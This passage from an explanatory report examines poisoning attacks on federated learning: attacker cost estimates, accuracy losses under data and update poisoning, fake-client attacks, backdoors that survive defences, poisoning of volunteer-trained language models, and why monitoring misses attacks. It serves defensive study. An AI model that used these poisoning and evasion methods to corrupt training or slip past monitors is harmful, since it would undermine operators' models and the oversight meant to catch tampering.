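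Attestation catches damaged or outdated software but not a chip that miscalculates while running the right program. If the official program itself contains a bug, attestation certifies the faulty program, and a proof of correct execution confirms that the client ran it correctly. Size limits such as range checks catch only extreme values. Signatures on sensor data don't reveal faulty sensors, because a stuck camera signs every picture it takes. Detecting faulty sensors therefore still requires device tests and comparisons between groups of devices.

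The table shows which safeguard removes each kind of corruption, what can still get through, and what the training method still has to tolerate.

| Kind of corruption | Safeguard | What can still get through | Tolerance still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or label fault | Device tests, second opinions on labels | Plausible false data | False data, including errors shared by many devices |
| Computation fault | Proof of training | Missing updates | Clients that drop out |
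| Static data poisoning | Signed sensor data, certified labels | Staged scenes, dishonest certifiers | False data |
| Adaptive data poisoning | Commitment to data before training, or a hidden model | Static data poisoning | False data that stay fixed |
| Update poisoning | Attestation with trusted execution, or proof of training | Static data poisoning if the data are fixed, otherwise adaptive | False data, and forged attestations if the hardware fails |
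| Update poisoning | Proof of limited size | Any update within the limit | Small harmful updates and slow backdoors |
| Protocol-level Byzantine behaviour | Proof of correct masking and valid inputs | Update poisoning within the permitted range | Harmful updates within that range |

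## Which kinds of corruption should a deployed system expect?

Every deployed system should expect faults, because broken sensors, mistaken labels and software bugs occur without an attacker. Whether it should also expect attacks depends on how many clients someone could control and what that would cost. Shejwalkar and colleagues gave the most detailed estimate in 2021, and argued that most research on poisoning assumed far too many corrupted clients. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which makes the phone keyboard Gboard.

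### Eight kinds of attacker, two of them practical

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by whether they poison data or updates, whether they can see the global model, and whether they act once before training or repeatedly during it. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of the eight possible combinations practical.

| What the attacker poisons | Sees the model | Timing | Assessment |
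|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | No | Once | Impossible, because anyone who controls the updates also sees the model |
| Updates | No | Repeatedly | Impossible for the same reason |
| Updates | Yes | Once | Unlikely, because repeating the attack would do more harm |
| Updates | Yes | Repeatedly | Practical |
| Data | No | Once | Practical |
| Data | No | Repeatedly | Impractical, because the attacker can't adapt the data to an unseen model |
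| Data | Yes | Once | Unlikely, because the attacker could poison updates instead |
| Data | Yes | Repeatedly | Unlikely for the same reason |

The two practical combinations are update poisoning and static data poisoning. The last row is adaptive data poisoning, which remains plausible for insiders at organisations, as discussed earlier. The argument against repeated data poisoning by attackers who can't see the model is also incomplete, because they may have other reasons to change the data. For example, a spammer can type new advertising phrases into a keyboard app every week without seeing the model.

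### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could control at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning. Leading attack papers of the time assumed up to 25%, and defence papers assumed up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. By comparison, 0.1% would be a million and 0.01% would be 100,000.

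The limit for update poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into each device. They could buy phones and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or exploit a popular app to take over its users' phones. Buying 100,000 phones at about $25 each would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and Android's checks for tampered devices, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training program. The same team could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach more than a tenth of the clients, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against that.

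These percentages are expert judgements rather than counts of corrupted clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues took them from surveys and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop in 2020. The estimates suit large apps better than small ones. For an app with 100,000 users, 0.01% is ten phones, which would cost $250. A thousand phones, about 1% of all clients, would cost $25,000. The engineers would still be expensive, but an attacker could far exceed the supposed limit.

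### How much accuracy would be lost?

To test these shares, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated up to 34,000 clients, and the server drew 25 or 50 of them per round. The data poisoners flipped labels and enlarged their datasets with noisy copies of their examples. In some tests, they chose the label to which a model trained on their own data gave the lowest probability. The update poisoners trained the model to increase its loss, then scaled the resulting update to suit the aggregation rule. Against the plain mean, they multiplied it by up to 10²⁰.

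The table shows the accuracy with the plain mean, in per cent. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

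The exact figures are uncertain. Later in the same paper, the losses on FEMNIST are about 5 points under data poisoning and 2 points under update poisoning, the reverse of the earlier order. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, and Shejwalkar and colleagues do not explain how they simulated this.

The results also make the plain mean look safer against update poisoning than it is. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the model stops learning once the server selects a single corrupted client. But they report the highest accuracy reached in any round, so a model that was good before the first attack still scores well. If 0.01% of clients are corrupted and the server selects 50 per round, only two or three of the 500 rounds on FEMNIST include a corrupted client. With 5,000 clients per round, at the upper end of what real systems use, about 39% of rounds would include one,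 and the plain mean would probably fail within the first few rounds.

Simple defenses prevent this. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at the shares of corrupted clients said to be practical reduced accuracy by more than 1 point. Even with 1% of clients corrupted, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than 1 point. In a longer test, 0.1% of clients poisoned their updates over 5,000 rounds. This did not affect accuracy with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and reduced it by less than 5 points with norm bounding.

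Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless recommend norm bounding for large systems because it takes little computation. The server only measures the length of each update, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 clients. With a tenth of the clients corrupted, norm bounding also lost less accuracy on FEMNIST than the trimmed mean.

### Limiting the size of each client's dataset

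The data poisoners in the main experiment held up to 50,000 examples each. On FEMNIST, each held 20,000, while an honest client had about 20. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, one such poisoner in a round with 49 honest clients would get 95% of the weight, even though only 0.1% of all clients were corrupted.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such datasets unrealistic because phones can process only a limited amount of data in a round. They put the practical maximum at 100 times the honest average. Below that limit, data poisoning by up to 0.1% of clients had a negligible effect under the robust rules, while its effect under the plain mean depended on the dataset. The limit should be lower when updates are weighted by number of examples. In the round with 49 honest clients, a poisoner with 100 times the average amount of data would still hold 67% of the weight, compared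 with 17% at ten times the average.

### What the argument leaves out

The experiments cover only untargeted attacks, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the greatest concern because they affect all users and can go unnoticed. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, and a competitor could profit from the difference. By this reasoning, even small losses matter. Yet they describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant when explaining the danger, and losses of 2 and 5 points as very low when reporting the results.

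Backdoors require fewer corrupted clients. The paper notes that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences of the time, although it is ineffective as an untargeted attack. In the earlier experiment with Reddit posts, the eight update poisoners made up 0.01% of the clients, while the data poisoners needed at least 0.5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the first share practical, but the second is above their limit for data poisoning.

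The experiment with Reddit posts shows that a system can be safe from a general loss of accuracy and still be open to a backdoor at the same level of corruption. The experiment used the plain mean, though, so it doesn't show that the backdoor would survive norm bounding.

### Do fake accounts make attacks cheap?

The 2021 estimates assume that the operator keeps out fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning. Farhadkhani and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on the equivalence between data poisoning and false gradients, consider fake accounts normal on web platforms, citing Facebook's removal of around 6 billion in 2019. They add that activists, companies and politicians have strong reasons to influence recommendation systems. These groups can claim that their false data are honest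 opinions, because there is often no correct answer to what a system should recommend.

The Facebook figure shows that accounts are easy to create, but it counts only the accounts that Facebook caught. A social media account also differs from a device that takes part in training, so the figure is weak evidence about how many fake clients a federated system would admit.

If fake clients do get in, they make both data poisoning and update poisoning easy. According to *MPAF* (2022), which introduced the attack of the same name, an attacker can use free software to run many imitation phones on one computer and fully control them. The attacker therefore doesn't have to break into anyone's device, and the difficulty of doing that was the main reason for the lower limit on update poisoning.

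*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost and effect of the two approaches. It assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one device in 100 has the targeted app. An attacker who wants 100 clients with real data therefore has to buy 10,000 devices for $10,000. Creating 100 fake clients takes only 100 devices, with or without the app, for $100.

Fake clients have no real data, so the attacker can't easily estimate what honest updates look like. Mozaffari and colleagues addressed this with a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their images, and uses the generated images to design harmful updates for the fake clients. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, not counting the fake ones. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

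| Attacker's clients | Accuracy with the median, 20% malicious | Cost | Accuracy with norm bounding, 10% malicious | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fake | 32.8% | $251 | 52.5% | $112 |
| One real, the rest fake | 13.3% | $250 | 49.5% | $111 |
| Three real, the rest fake | 11.7% | $300 | 46.2% | $300 |
| Five real, the rest fake | 11.5% | $500 | 44.8% | $500 |
| All real | 10.6% | $20,000 | 41.7% | $10,000 |

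With one real client, the attack did almost as much damage against the median as it would have with 200, even though that client had only one picture of an aeroplane and no pictures from three of the ten classes. The generator mostly reproduced the one aeroplane with some random changes. The attacker apparently needs only a rough idea of what honest updates look like.

The prices are assumptions, and the total cost depends on the size of the system. An attacker would need about 111 million fake clients to control a tenth of all clients in a system with a billion honest ones. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that nobody could add fake clients to Gboard or Apple's Siri on a large scale. They see a greater danger in apps built on third-party software and in networks of traffic cameras or wi-fi routers.

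The operator's admission checks therefore largely determine which attack to expect. If anyone can register a client and the server accepts updates from any program, update poisoning by fake clients is the cheapest attack. If each client must prove that it is a genuine device running the genuine program, fake clients fail the check. The attacker then needs real phones and can only feed them false data, unless they can defeat the check.

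### Tests under more realistic conditions

Some later researchers have used the 2021 estimates as a standard. *BadSampler* (2024), for example, tests a new poisoning attack entirely within the parameter ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues called practical. Others have set their own standards. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats 1% to 10% of clients as a realistic corrupted share, which is 10 to 100 times the 2021 limit for data poisoning and 100 to 1,000 times the limit for update poisoning.

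Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks with 100 clients, and the server drew ten at random each round. Attackers could not scale up their updates or see honest ones. Clients held different mixtures of data, slower devices did less training, and some lost their connection before sending an update. For comparison, the team repeated the tests with evenly divided data, equally fast devices and reliable connections.

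Chen and colleagues also measured success differently, averaging the backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training and recording how much it fluctuated. Attack papers often report the success rate after the last round, which may happen to be a good one for the attacker.

Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under realistic conditions, the results depended much more on the data. Several attacks still worked well on small colour images, film reviews and news articles. On hospital records, an attack that uses rare examples stayed effective, but model replacement and two other attacks had little success. On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at a certain share of malicious clients, but accuracy on normal data also collapsed, which an operator would notice.

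The preprint leaves out the results for untargeted attacks and still contains a drafting note, so its findings are provisional. It also overstates how much random selection hinders an attacker. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at one in 100,000 when the server draws a tenth of the clients each round, but this is the chance that one particular client is drawn five times in a row. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%. Backdoors can also build up over non-consecutive rounds.

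Chen and colleagues reviewed nine federated learning platforms from companies including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and found that seven list no protection against poisoning. IBM's offers Krum, and Alibaba's offers several defences, including Krum and Bulyan. The platforms are software packages, some only for simulations, so an operator may have added defences of its own. Seven of the nine support differential privacy, which normally includes norm bounding if an operator uses it to protect whole users rather than individual records.

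### Hospitals and banks

Organisations are harder to take over than phones and can check their own data. A hospital, for example, can look through its records and correct wrong labels. Update poisoning also requires lasting access to an organisation's systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that this differs from a typical data breach, in which the intruder stays briefly and steals information without changing the software.

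The people who supply the data are a more likely source of false examples. Zhang and colleagues mention that WeBank, a Chinese bank, uses federated learning to rate the credit of small firms. Such a firm has an obvious reason to make its accounts look better. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated this kind of attack with 50 organisations, each of which trained on data from many users. Each corrupted user supplied 100 times as much data as an honest user, and the corrupted users were either spread evenly across the organisations or concentrated in a few. Neither arrangement noticeably reduced accuracy, even with the plain mean, because honest users or honest organisations greatly outnumbered the corrupted ones.

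The result may not apply to small networks, because one fully corrupted organisation holds 20% of the weight among five equal members, compared with 2% among 50. The result also doesn't cover a firm that only wants to improve its own rating, because such a targeted attack would hardly change the model's average accuracy.

Hospitals should expect uneven label quality even if nobody cheats. Chen and colleagues note that large hospitals typically misdiagnose less often than small ones and hold more data. Weighting hospitals by their number of patients would therefore favour the more reliable labels. A robust rule could do harm by discarding a specialist hospital along with a careless one. Checking records at the source avoids this problem.

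### Language models trained by volunteers

A language model trained on private text from phones faces the same risks as any other model trained on phones. But if volunteers lend their own computers and run the training code on them, they can replace the code without unlocking a device or evading a malware scanner, so the cost argument for a limit of 0.01% no longer applies. The organisers should expect update poisoning from the start, as well as computation faults on untested machines.

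If the training text is public, the organisers can repeat a volunteer's work and compare the results. Suppose they recompute 5% of the updates, chosen at random after the volunteers have sent them. An attacker who sends 100 false updates has a 0.6% chance of escaping every check, but one who sends a single false update has a 95% chance. The organisers therefore also need to clip each update to limit the damage that one false update can do. The comparison also has to allow for rounding differences between chips, and an attacker could use that allowance to push the model slowly in one direction.

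If the volunteers also supply the text, recomputing updates has the same gap as a proof of training: it does not prevent data poisoning.

### Why attacks may go unnoticed

An operator's record of past incidents is a poor guide to how often attacks happen. A fault that stops training is hard to miss, but a slight loss of accuracy looks like the model's normal limit, and a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. If ten attacks take place and the operator has an independent 10% chance of noticing each one, there is a 35% chance that it notices none of them. With an 80% chance of noticing each one, that probability falls to about one in ten million. A clean record is therefore good evidence that attacks are rare only if the operator knows that its monitoring works.

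The operator can measure this by adding corrupted clients to a test copy of the system and counting how many attacks its monitoring detects. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking how much accuracy fluctuates as well as its level, because some attacks in their tests caused visible swings. That would still miss an attack that neither lowers normal accuracy nor makes it fluctuate, such as the backdoor based on rare examples in the hospital records.
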